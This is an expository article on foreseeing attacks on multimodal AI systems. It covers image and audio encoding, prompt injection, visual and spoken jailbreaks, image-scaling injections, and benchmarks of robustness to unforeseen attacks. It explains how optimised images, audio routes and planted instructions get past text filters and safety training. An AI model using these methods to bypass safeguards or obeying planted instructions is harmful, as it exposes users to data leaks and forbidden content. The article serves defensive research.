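# Anticipating Future Attacks on Multimodal AI Systems

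## How multimodal systems take in inputs and how they are attacked

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one modality (kind of data), such as text, images, audio or video. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all multimodal. For example, a user can give any of them a photograph of a restaurant bill and ask in writing what the total is. In real use, the model usually runs with filters that screen its inputs and outputs, tools that let it search the web or send messages, and permissions that determine which files it can open. The model and these components together make up a deployed system.

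Each new modality has brought attacks that developers had not prepared for. Anticipating future attacks means finding weaknesses before attackers do. Researchers try to do this by reasoning from known flaws, running programs that search for inputs that cause failures, and extrapolating from measured success rates. They also build defences meant to withstand attacks that were not used in training them. All of this work depends on how a picture or a sound enters a language model.

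### From pixels to tokens

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The model computes on these vectors, so images must be converted to vectors too. According to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026), most multimodal models do this with the same three parts: a pre-trained encoder that extracts features from the image, a small connector that converts those features into vectors of the right size, and a language model that developers trained separately on text.

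An assistant that looks at screenshots of its user's screen, answers questions about them and can send email might run on Gemma 3, an open model from Google. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the model processes images. The screenshot comes in at 896 × 896 pixels. The vision encoder divides it into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, each 14 × 14 pixels, and computes a vector for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring vectors shrinks the grid to 16 × 16. A linear projection (multiplication by a matrix) then gives the remaining 256 vectors the width the language model expects. These vectors join those of the user's typed question in one sequence, and the same layers process both. If the screenshot contains a sentence, the model may well treat it much as if somebody had typed it.

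The amount of image detail a model keeps depends on its settings. Gemma 4 can represent an image with anywhere from 70 to 1,120 vectors. In Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the 12-billion-parameter version scores 88.4 on questions about infographics with 1,120 vectors and 58.7 with 280. Some small print that the model can read with more vectors, including text an attacker put there, is presumably unreadable with fewer.

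Audio can reach the language model through a transcription pipeline or direct encoding. In a transcription pipeline, a speech recogniser converts speech to text and the language model receives only the transcript, which *AuRA* (2026) describes as a bottleneck between speech and language. In direct encoding, an audio encoder converts sound into vectors for the language model, as a vision encoder does with images. The smaller Gemma 4 models, for example, encode sound in 40-millisecond chunks and pass the vectors straight to the language model. The difference matters for security because an ordinary text filter can check a transcript but not these vectors. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) found that the behaviour of one direct-audio model, Ultravox, was almost indistinguishable from that of a matched transcription pipeline, though another, Qwen2-Audio, behaved quite differently.

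A few recent models drop the separate encoder. Gemma 4 12B projects raw patches of 48 × 48 pixels and raw 40-millisecond slices of sound directly into the language model. Harwath and colleagues tested whether the language model now does the encoder's work. They gave it the same speech recordings alongside different texts and pictures, and found that this context hardly affected its internal representation of the speech in the first 12 of its 48 layers, but began to change it after that. So the early layers act as an encoder, and attacks that distort an encoder's output probably still have a target.

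### The basic vocabulary

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err or misbehave. In a harmless case, someone changes the pixels in a photograph of a cat too slightly for people to notice, and a model labels it a toaster. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), mentions a more dangerous case, in which altered images made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

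A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce something its developer forbids. For example, a museum's chatbot might be told never to give away the answers to the children's quiz, but a visitor gets them by photographing the quiz sheet and asking the chatbot to describe a completed copy. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads for its user, who is usually the victim. For example, the owner of a gardening website might add a line in pale grey telling AI systems to end every summary with the word "pineapple". A user who asks for a summary of the site then sees the word at the end without knowing why.

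A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In the gardening site example, the attacker wants one odd word in the summary, knows only that AI systems read the site, and can change only the site's text. What an attacker knows depends largely on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the whole model, including its internal numbers, as does anyone who downloads Gemma. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and look at the outputs, as with a chatbot on a website. Gray-box access is in between, as when a company builds a private model around a public vision encoder.

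People compute attack success rate over different totals, so the same test can produce different rates. Suppose a tester has 100 requests that the museum bot should refuse and tries each one ten times. If the bot complies 50 times, each time on a different request, the success rate is 5% of attempts but 50% of requests. Both rates are correct, but the second matters more to an attacker who can keep trying.

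Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. The museum might pay two students to spend an afternoon trying to get quiz answers out of the bot before the public can use it. The results also depend on whether the testers attack the model alone or the whole system. Google DeepMind ran its safety tests of Gemma 4 without safety filters, so they measured the model itself. A deployed system with added filters and tools could do better or worse.

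### Where an attacker can act

The most obvious place to attack the screenshot assistant is its input. Anyone who can put something on the user's screen, including advertisers and people who email the user, can get it into the model. The change can be small. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Wu and colleagues on web-browsing agents, in which attacks that imperceptibly changed less than 5% of a page's pixels succeeded 67% of the time. Letting the agent reflect for longer, a common way to make it more reliable, raised the attack success rate in some set-ups.

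The encoder is a weak point of its own because developers reuse public encoders, so one encoder's flaws can carry over into many products. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) reviews work in which Dong and colleagues optimised images against public vision encoders and then showed them to Google's Bard chatbot, whose internals they could not see. Bard described the images wrongly. An attacker can also tamper with the encoder itself. In another study covered in the review, a hidden trigger planted in a shared encoder made the models built on it produce false descriptions, although nobody had altered their language models.

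Attacks can also target the joint representation, the vector space that images and text share after encoding. Shayegani and colleagues made images whose vectors lay close to those of harmful content, paired them with bland questions, and got harmful answers without any access to the language model. Other attacks divide the harmful content between image and text. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where each is harmless alone and the harm arises only when the model combines them. A filter that checks the image and the question separately would find nothing harmful in either.

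The system also takes in material that it fetches for itself. If the assistant searches the user's mailbox to answer a question, an old attachment becomes an input that the user never chose to show it. The problem is worse in systems that keep a memory or pass material among several agents. Gu and colleagues showed that a single adversarial image could jailbreak a large population of multimodal agents.

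When a model can use tools, a bad input can lead it to take a wrong action instead of just giving a wrong answer. Fu and colleagues used altered images to make a model call tools, such as calendar management, that the user's text had not requested. The screenshot assistant can send email, which can carry private information out of the system. There is less research on this stage of an attack. *Secure Agentic AI and Multimodal Intelligence in 6G Communication Systems* (2026) criticizes most multimodal surveys for studying the model but leaving out what happens once a bad input reaches the agent's memory, its tool calls or other agents.

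### Why pixels are easier to optimise against than words

Many of these attacks use optimisation. The attacker defines a score for how close the model is to doing what they want, then adjusts the input to raise it. Jain and colleagues describe the usual form, in which the attacker looks for the change that raises the score most within a fixed size limit, meant to keep a person from noticing the change.

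Images suit this procedure very well. Call the pixel values $x_i$ and the score $\ell$. With white-box access the attacker can compute, in one backward pass through the model, the slope $g_i$ of the score with respect to every pixel value at once. For small changes $\delta_i$,

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

If no value may move by more than $\epsilon$, the best choice under this approximation is to move each one by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its slope, and the score rises by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. That sum is long. An 896 × 896 colour image has about 2.4 million values. Suppose the score is the logarithm of the odds that the model says "toaster", the average slope is a mere millionth per brightness level, and each value may move by two levels out of 255. The total gain is then about 4.8, enough to turn even odds into odds of roughly 120 to 1. No single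 pixel contributed anything worth mentioning. (The straight-line approximation breaks down over longer distances, so in practice attackers take many small steps and recompute the slopes each time.)

Text can't be changed in small steps. Gemma 4's vocabulary has about 262,000 entries, and a user can't type anything that falls between one token's vector and the next. The slopes still exist, but they usually point to a spot that matches no token. The attacker has to swap whole tokens and run the model again to see whether the swap helped, and a string of only 20 tokens has about 10<sup>108</sup> possibilities. A swapped word is also easy for a person to spot. Pixel brightness also comes in whole levels, but 256 ordered levels are close enough to a continuous scale for the slopes to be useful.

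This freedom carries over to the encoder's output vectors, which need not match the vector for any entry in the vocabulary. A picture can therefore put the language model into states that no typed sentence would produce, and so can directly encoded sound.

This makes text harder to attack by optimisation, but not safe. Li and colleagues list optimised text prefixes and suffixes among the established white-box jailbreaks, and many other text jailbreaks use only role-play or clever framing. Attackers with black-box access also lack gradients, so they optimise against a public substitute model and hope the result transfers, as it did with Bard.

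### The current range of attacks

Jain and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal. Integrity attacks make the model produce wrong outputs, safety attacks make it produce forbidden content, control attacks make it follow the attacker's instructions, and poisoning attacks corrupt it during training so that it misbehaves later. Of the 65 studies they characterise in full, 20 fall under integrity, 21 under safety, 14 under control and 11 under poisoning, with one study counted twice. More than half (36) assume only black-box access, so most don't require a stolen model.

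Of the 65 studies Jain and colleagues reviewed, 58 involve images or video, 9 involve audio, and only 4 target video specifically. Audio seems to be understudied rather than safe. When Yang and colleagues red-teamed models that accept audio, spoken versions of harmful requests had high success rates, and Roh and colleagues raised the rates further by varying language and accent. Jain and colleagues also excluded work that had not been peer reviewed, so their counts lag somewhat behind the field.

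Other surveys classify attacks differently. *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups them by modality, with separate headings for image, video, audio and speech. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) groups them by the direction of harm between data and model. It puts jailbreaks and poisoning in one class, because in both cases data harms a model, and gives the copying of a model through its answers a separate class. Li and colleagues group attacks by whether they act on a single modality, the alignment between modalities, or the fusion of modalities.

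The choice of classification matters for anticipating attacks. For example, a slightly altered image can make a model produce very long outputs and run up its owner's computing bill. Sorted by modality, this is one more image attack. Vassilev and colleagues have a category for attacks on availability, and seeing the attack there can lead an analyst to ask what else could exhaust the system, perhaps a long recording. Jain and colleagues object to sorting by modality on similar grounds, since it separates attacks that belong together. Li and colleagues' scheme is probably the most useful of these for anticipating attacks, because a new modality will also need aligning and fusing.

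### Known attacks and the next one

Suppose the screenshot assistant's developer wants to protect it and starts with a well-known list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation. The August 2026 edition ranked prompt injection first for the third year running despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. So the developer collects a thousand screenshots with planted instructions, trains a filter on half of them, and finds that the attacks' success rate on the other half drops from, say, 40% to 2%.

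That is a real gain against the attacks on the list. But the 2% is weak evidence of how well the filter would stop an instruction split across two screenshots that are each harmless alone, or attacks through voice messages if the developer adds those next spring. It is also weak evidence of how the filter would do against an attacker who has studied it and tuned the attack to it. Developers who train a filter on a thousand examples of one type of attack are assuming they know which modality an attack will come through and what type it will be. Li and colleagues argue that defences for multimodal models can no longer rely on either assumption.

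Developers can instead anticipate attacks by starting from the system. Whatever the next attack looks like, strangers can put things on the user's screen, and the assistant can send email to anyone. From these facts, the developer can work out which channels to probe and what the worst outcome would be (private mail going to a stranger). The developer can then limit that outcome directly, for example by having the assistant ask before it writes to a new address. This check works even if nobody recognises the attack. However, users tire of confirming things and start clicking yes, and the check does nothing about a summary that an attacker has quietly falsified.

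A list of attacks has the advantage that someone can test every item on it, but this leaves the attacks missing from the list untested. Which attacks are missing depends on what the developer had in mind when building the defence.

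## What makes an attack unforeseen

An attack is unforeseen if the defender did not consider it when building the defence. This depends on who the defender is and when they built the defence. An attack that is years old can still surprise a company where nobody has read about it, but it is no longer unforeseen there once someone adds it to the company's tests. In *Position*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) model an attacker whose set of known attacks can grow over time but never shrinks, so they want defences to have adversarial resilience (quick recovery from new attacks) as well as robustness.

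*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives an early definition for attacks on image classifiers, models that give each picture one label from a fixed list. It calls an attack unforeseen if the defence's designer did not know of it and a person would still give the altered picture the same label. Without the second condition, replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a toaster would count as an attack.

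### Four grades of novelty

Suppose the developer of the screenshot assistant trained a filter on 500 screenshots containing planted written instructions. An attack can be new to this filter in four ways.

| Grade | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New instance | Only the details; the working principle is one the filter has met | The same kind of planted instruction in other words and another font |
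| New family | The working principle, in a modality the defender covered | Faint pixel changes that steer the model without any written words |
| New route | The way into the system | A spoken instruction, after the developer adds voice messages |
| New goal | What the attacker wants | An image that makes the assistant write at enormous length and run up the bill |

One attack can be new in several of these ways at once. The grades describe what the defender missed, and even a new instance can do a lot of damage. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guardrail models, which screen prompts for other models, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy was 6.5 points lower on the new prompts, while Nemotron-Safety-8B's fell from 64.8% to 24.1%. Some of the public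 prompts may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate their scores on those prompts.

Other attacks are harder to grade. One example is a spoken version of a jailbreak that works when typed, such as a role-play framing. It is barely a new instance against an assistant that transcribes speech, but it is a new route against one that encodes sound directly, because it bypasses the text filter. The same recording can therefore get different grades against two products that look identical to their users. If the attack also depends on tone of voice, which a transcript would lose, it is arguably a new family too.

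An old image-processing flaw in a new product is another hard case. Many AI products shrink large images before passing them to the model. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images that look harmless at full size but reveal text instructions when shrunk. The security firm used such images to extract user data from systems including Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant. Google Assistant and the AI agent Genspark were also vulnerable. Yet image-scaling attacks on AI were already known, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack*.

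Both the attack family and the modality were old. The route was new only to developers who hadn't realized that the picture the user sees can differ from the one the model gets. The possible goals had changed more. A hidden image can make a model that only labels pictures give a wrong label, but it can make an assistant with tools leak data. I would call this attack unforeseen but foreseeable, since anyone who knew the old flaw could have asked which new products shrink images.

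### A mathematical definition

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, put the idea into mathematics. They define a threat model as a function $N$ that gives each input $x$ a neighbourhood $N(x)$, the set of all versions of $x$ that the attacker can produce, including $x$ itself. This is narrower than the usual meaning, because it covers what attackers can change but not what they want or know. Let $y$ be the right answer and $\ell$ the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The adversarial risk of a model $f$ is its expected worst-case loss:

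$$L_N(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is the share of inputs for which the attacker has at least one version that the model answers incorrectly.

The learner trains against a source threat model $S$, but the attacker uses a target threat model $T$. The attacker is unforeseen if $T$ strictly contains $S$, so that the attacker can do everything the learner trained against and more. This definition doesn't distinguish small departures from large ones. If the learner trains against changes of up to eight brightness levels per pixel, an attacker who can make changes of up to nine is unforeseen, and so is one who adds a completely different kind of distortion.

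Since the attacker has more options under $T$, the risk $L_T(f)$ is never lower than $L_S(f)$. To limit how much higher it can be, Dai and colleagues split the model into a feature extractor $h$, which turns the input into a vector, and a classifier that works on this vector. They then measure how far an attacker can move the features, which they call variation:

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2\Big].$$

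The worst input in $S(x)$ and the worst input in $T(x)$ both lie in $T(x)$, so their features can't be further apart than the maximum in $V(h,T)$. If the classifier stretches distances by a factor of at most $\sigma$, and the loss by at most $\rho$, it follows that

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

For example, with $\rho=1$, $\sigma=2$ and $V(h,T)=0.1$, the new attack can raise the risk by at most 0.2. An attack that barely changes a model's features adds little risk.

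The learner doesn't know $T$ and so can't compute $V(h,T)$. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that there is an expansion function $s$, an increasing function that goes to zero as its input does and satisfies $V(h,T)\le s(V(h,S))$ for every feature extractor the learner might end up with. If such a function exists, keeping features steady under known attacks helps keep them steady under unknown ones.

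That is a big assumption. Dai and colleagues prove it for a class of linear feature extractors when both threat models limit the size of pixel changes. For neural networks they have only measurements. They took 315 snapshots of networks in training for each of two source attacks. Variation under the target attacks stayed below a straight line with a fairly small slope, but these targets also only limited the size of changes. They warn that the bound can be loose and may predict real losses poorly.

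They also give a case where the assumption fails. If $S$ contains only the unaltered input, every model has zero variation on $S$, however much its features change under a real attack. I think this matters a lot for new modalities. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on altered images but only on clean sound. A feature extractor's output could be unaffected by the images but change drastically with small changes in the sound, and its variation on $S$ would still be zero. Unless the developer can rule out such extractors, measurements on images can't bound the effect of altered sound. The theorem also doesn't cover attacks with a new goal, because they change the loss $\ell$ rather than the neighbourhood.

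In experiments, some new families of attack sharply reduced accuracy and others had almost no effect. One classifier, trained against pixel changes of limited total size, got 88.5% of clean pictures right and 66.7% under the attack it had trained on. Accuracy fell to 0.8% when the attacker could also shift pixels around slightly, but stayed at 66.5% when the attacker could change colours instead of shifting pixels, in addition to the original attack. Adding a penalty on variation during training raised the 0.8% to 34.4% and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about three points.

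### How training on one attack carries over to others

Kang and colleagues had already tested this on a larger scale in 2019, using eight attacks. Three limit the size of the pixel changes. L∞ caps the change to each pixel value, L2 caps a total in which large changes count extra, and L1 caps the plain sum of the changes. The other five warp the image, alter it in the compressed form used by JPEG files, or add fog, snow or a textured pattern known as Gabor noise. The researchers trained 48 models on attacked images with their correct labels, a method called adversarial training.

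They tested each model against each attack at six strengths and scored its accuracy relative to the best that models trained on that attack had reached. A score of 100 therefore means that the model matched that best accuracy, not that it was 100% accurate. The last column below averages the scores on the six attacks other than L∞ and L2.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Score against L∞ | Mean score on the six other attacks |
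|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, up to 4 levels | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, up to 16 levels | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L2, best setting | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ and L2 together, best setting | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Training on L2 attacks alone more than tripled the score on attacks the model had not been trained on, so some protection carried over. But stronger L∞ training improved the models against L∞ attacks while weakening them against all others, which a developer who tested only with L∞ would have missed. Training on both attacks took twice the computing power of training on L2 alone and added 0.2 points.

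In a 2023 rewrite of the paper under the same title, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the suite to 19 attacks, 18 of them new, and used eight as the core of the benchmark. This time they reported plain accuracy. ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier, averaged 1.6% across those eight attacks. The best model, DINOv2, averaged 27.7%, compared with 86.1% on clean images. Its lead came from large-scale pre-training rather than training on attacks, so general progress in computer vision had helped somewhat.

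### Average and worst-case robustness

All of these averages can hide a disaster. Suppose a model keeps 60%, 55%, 50% and 4% accuracy under four attacks. The average is about 42%. But an attacker who knows about the fourth attack will simply use it, which leaves 4%. An attacker who can pick a different attack for each picture may do better still, because some of the pictures that survive the fourth attack may fall to one of the others. So 4% is the most the model can keep:

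$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_A c_A(x)\Big]\;\le\;\min_A \mathbb{E}_x\big[c_A(x)\big],$$

where $c_A(x)$ is 1 if the model gets $x$ right under attack $A$ and 0 if it doesn't.

The average also depends on which attacks the tester includes. Adding three close copies of the 60% attack raises it to about 50%, though the model is no safer. If the developer instead raises the three good results to 80%, the average climbs to 61%, but an attacker can still hold the model to 4% at most. An average makes sense for hazards that nobody chooses, such as real fog, and some sense if most attackers know only one attack each.

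Real models show the same pattern. In Kaufmann and colleagues' results, ConvNeXt-V2-large averaged 19.2% accuracy across the eight core attacks but scored 0.0% under the JPEG attack.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended models on small pictures in ten classes, using nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in all. None of the models had trained on all of them. As in Kang and colleagues' work, the score compares a model with one trained on exactly the attack being tested. The best average score was 67.76, but no model scored above 3.30 on its own worst attack.

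The score of 3.30 is a percentage of the specialist's accuracy, though people sometimes quote it as 3.3% robustness. If the specialist gets 60% of the pictures right, a score of 3.30 means getting about 2% right. On their worst attack, all 16 models did worse than random guessing, which would get 10% right.

The model with the best average score did not have the best worst-case score. It got 88.87% of clean pictures right, while the model that did have the best worst-case score got only 72.47%. Training one kind of model for longer generally raised its average score but lowered its worst-case score. A developer who picks models by their average score could easily make the worst case worse.

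A worst-case score depends on which attacks are included. An attack strong enough to obscure the image completely would reduce every model's score to zero, and the developer would learn nothing from it. Scoring models relative to a specialist partly solves this, because if even the specialist can't resist an attack, other models are compared against a low score. A worst-case score over 180 attacks still doesn't measure robustness to attacks outside that set.

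### Newer evidence

These benchmarks used image classifiers far simpler than today's multimodal models, so I would treat their exact numbers as historical. The more recent results below, from text, agents and network security, give some idea of whether the pattern has held.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of new instances with new families, using detectors of network attacks. Zaro had planned to use altered versions of known attacks as stand-ins for unknown ones, but a sanity check on truly unfamiliar families showed that they were poor stand-ins. Four detectors, each set to raise false alarms on about 1% of harmless traffic, caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of the altered attacks, even under the strongest realistic alterations. Zaro then removed one whole family at a time from the training data, retrained the detectors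 and tested them on the missing family. Their average detection rates ranged from 22.8% to 76.2%, depending on the detector. A second dataset showed the same gap.

But families missing from training aren't always hard to catch. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) ran the same kind of test on AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. AdvGuard caught 99.98% of attacks from missing families, with no false alarms. All four families in that test had the same goal, so they presumably leave similar traces. People choose how to divide attacks into families, and two families may look much the same to a detector. In contrast, *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found that training malware detectors against either of two attack types didn't reliably protect them against the other.

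New attack goals have caused some of the largest failures. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports that the original version of a guardrail used in a real product scored 21.56 on misinformation about territorial sovereignty, a category that came up in live traffic. Deployment required a score of 95, and the guardrail reached 98.98 after retraining. The retrained version also scored above 92 on three published jailbreak methods that were not in its training data, so in this case new attack families were much less of a problem than a new kind of harm. Another guardrail, designed to learn from unusual inputs, never responded to the new categories because it classified them as ordinary.

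*Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) reports an even bigger gap. Its safety system for AI agents caught all 176 harmful scenarios in a test where people try to use an agent against others. It stopped only 4 of 27 attacks in a second test, where planted instructions turn the agent against its own side, for example by sending money to the attacker. The change of goal probably explains only a small part of the gap, because a general language model, asked to judge both sets of cases without special preparation, caught 62.7% and 59.3%. The attack route also changed, and many of the system's rules were tied to particular tools, while the second test used different ones.

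### Specifying effects instead of attacks

One might object that a specification can't cover unforeseen attacks, because it has to define what a system must withstand and nobody can describe these attacks in advance. A developer can't promise to resist "everything else", and a customer can't test such a promise. Adversarial risk is also undefined until somebody chooses $N(x)$, the set of inputs an attacker can use in place of $x$. If $N(x)$ contains every possible input, no useful model can do well.

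I think this objection is right about attacks but not about their effects. For example, the screenshot assistant's check on new addresses enforces a requirement (no private mail to anyone the user has not approved) that applies to every attack family and route. Kang and colleagues' definition is somewhat similar, since it allows any distortion that doesn't change the picture's true label and requires only the right answer. Zhang and Jiang go further and define harm to an agent's owner as any sequence of actions that leaves the owner worse off by the owner's own standards.

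Detecting such harm is much harder than defining it. Forwarding an email to an outside address is fine for one company and a leak for another, so a filter that checks only the action can't distinguish the two. Zhang and Jiang's system missed payments of ordinary size to an attacker's account because it had no information about whom the user meant to pay. Adding the user's request to the text the system examined wasn't enough, and they concluded that a defence has to compare the request with the action in a structured way. Some attacks don't produce an action to check. In one of the 27 cases, advertising planted in a hotel description affected only what the agent told its user.

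General rules may also help in training. *SecureCAI* (2026) reports that attacks from categories outside the training data succeeded 7.9% of the time against its model, compared with 50.5% for standard constitutional AI, which trains models on written principles. *SecureCAI* attributes this to its principle-based approach, but the baseline uses principles too, so the difference must come from what the principles cover or from something else in the training.

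A list of forbidden effects can, at least in theory, cover new families and new routes, but not a goal that nobody thought to forbid. NIST, the US standards institute, lists misuse as an attack on generative AI but not on predictive AI, which makes sense because a model that only sorts pictures can't write anything forbidden. If a specification was written for an assistant that could only read and send email, it won't cover theft when the developer lets the assistant make payments.

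## Predicting weaknesses in new modalities from known ones

The developer of the screenshot assistant plans to add voice messages next spring. Nobody has attacked the voice version, because it doesn't exist yet. But people have attacked other systems that contain the same kinds of parts, and the developer can reason from those attacks to the new product. The argument has three premises:

- A component, such as an encoder, an image resizer or the language model itself, has a known weakness.
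- The new product connects this component to a model with more power or more trust.
- The product's safety training did not cover the route through this component.

So the weakness will probably reappear in the new product.

Any of the premises can be false. Someone may have fixed the component, the new product may be no more powerful than the old one, or safety training on text may carry over to speech without further work. The argument also depends on an attack on one system working on another, which it often does not.

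### What a failed attack proves

In 2023 it was unclear whether chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests were vulnerable to optimised inputs. Researchers had known for a decade that optimised images fooled image classifiers, but optimised text mostly failed against these chatbots. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) investigated whether the chatbots were robust or the attacks were weak.

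ARCA and GBDA are attacks that search for a string of tokens that makes a model produce a chosen toxic phrase. In these tests, they could change up to 30 tokens of the user's message. When these tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, and 61% of the time against a chat version of LLaMA. Against Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to avoid toxic output, ARCA succeeded 8% of the time and GBDA 1%. Even these low figures come from lenient scoring, which counted an answer as toxic if it contained the target words anywhere. In one case, Vicuna swore at the user and then said it was joking.

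The 8% may reflect weak attacks rather than effective safety training. Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on tasks that they knew had a solution. They took text from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token strings in front of it, and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. Sometimes nearly every string led to the same token, but about one in a million led to a different one. The attack had to make the model produce that rare token. Brute force had already found a string that worked, so a strong enough attack would pass every test. ARCA passed 11.1% of them and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they still passed only 30.6% and 9.5%.

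An attack this weak reveals very little when it fails. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a harmful input exists, and then runs an attack that finds existing solutions 11.1% of the time. If the attack finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.889}{0.5\times 0.889+0.5}\approx 0.47 .$$

The developer has gone from 50% to 47%. The real change should probably be smaller, because Carlini and colleagues expected models with safety training to be harder to attack than GPT-2.

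Images gave a very different result. Carlini and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels, with white-box access, until the model began its answer with the toxic phrase. This worked in 100% of cases on all four vision models they tried, including LLaVA and two versions of MiniGPT-4, which use Vicuna as their language model. LLaVA needed the smallest changes. (The paper calls it ten times more vulnerable than the others, but its average distortions differ from theirs by a factor of only three to five.)

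Some vectors could make Vicuna misbehave, and the text attacks were too weak to show that no typed input could do the same. Carlini and colleagues therefore conjectured that a better text attack might also get harmful output from an aligned language model. They were right to call it a conjecture, since an image can produce vectors that match no token. The image results therefore didn't prove that a text with the same effect existed.

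About a month later, Zou and colleagues (2023) published such an attack, called GCG. It finds a suffix to add to a harmful request, using the gradient of the score to estimate which token swaps would help. The suffixes worked on many requests and also worked on other models. The search had improved in that month, while the text modality and the models' safety training had not changed.

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, reached the image result independently, shortly before Carlini and colleagues. They optimised a single image to make a model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. The same image also made the model comply with quite different requests that were not used in the optimisation, including some about violent crimes. A text attack with the same objective and number of steps took about 12 times as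 much computing.

Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker has far more possible inputs to choose from with an image than with text. MiniGPT-4 turns a 224 × 224 pixel image into 32 vectors, the same number as for 32 tokens of text. There are about 10<sup>362,507</sup> such images, compared with 10<sup>128</sup> strings of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. The larger number of inputs helps attackers only because they can follow gradients instead of searching at random.

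### From typed to spoken jailbreaks

In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether jailbreaks that work when typed also work when spoken. They used five omni-models, which are models trained to handle several modalities together. Four were open models (two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni and InteractiveOmni), and the fifth was OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio.

They took 100 harmful requests, rewrote them with three published text jailbreaks, and converted the results to audio with a text-to-speech program. They also ran four attacks that other researchers had designed for audio. Another model then scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how specifically and convincingly it complied. The figures below are averages of these scores across the five models, so they measure harmfulness, not attack success rates.

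| Attack | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (automatically developed strategies) | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| ReNeLLM (request nested in another task) | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Best two attacks designed for audio | – | 0.62 each |
| Other two attacks designed for audio | – | 0.24 and 0.23 |

An audio recording of PAP, a text jailbreak, was more effective than every attack designed for audio and took almost no effort to make. Typed jailbreaks were still more effective on average, so attackers have little reason to use audio when they can enter text.

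Some attackers can reach a model only by voice, for example through a voice assistant with no keyboard. To simulate this, Chen and colleagues picked the jailbreaks that had scored at least 0.75 on Qwen3-Omni and played them to the other four models. PAP averaged 0.71, compared with 0.27 and 0.21 for the two attacks that need only audio. The comparison favours PAP somewhat because it leaves out the requests on which PAP had already failed.

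Chen and colleagues explain the carry-over with a theorem. Let $\delta$ be the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's internal representations of the spoken and the typed jailbreaks. The probabilities of an unsafe answer then satisfy

$$\left|P_{\text{spoken}}-P_{\text{typed}}\right|\le\sqrt{\delta/2}.$$

If the model represents speech and text identically, then $\delta=0$ and every typed jailbreak works equally well in speech. The same is true of an error-free transcription pipeline. If $\delta$ is 2 or more, the bound is at least 1 and rules nothing out.

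For PAP on the larger Qwen2.5-Omni model, the estimated $\delta$ was 0.02, which limits the difference to 0.10. The harmfulness score, which has the same bound, fell by 0.09, from 0.84 to 0.75. On InteractiveOmni, all three estimates were above 3, and all three jailbreaks lost more than half their score when spoken. But the estimates don't predict the size of the loss very well. On the same Qwen model, AutoDAN-Turbo had an estimated $\delta$ of 0.22 and ReNeLLM had one of 3.33, yet their scores fell by almost the same amount (0.25 and 0.26).

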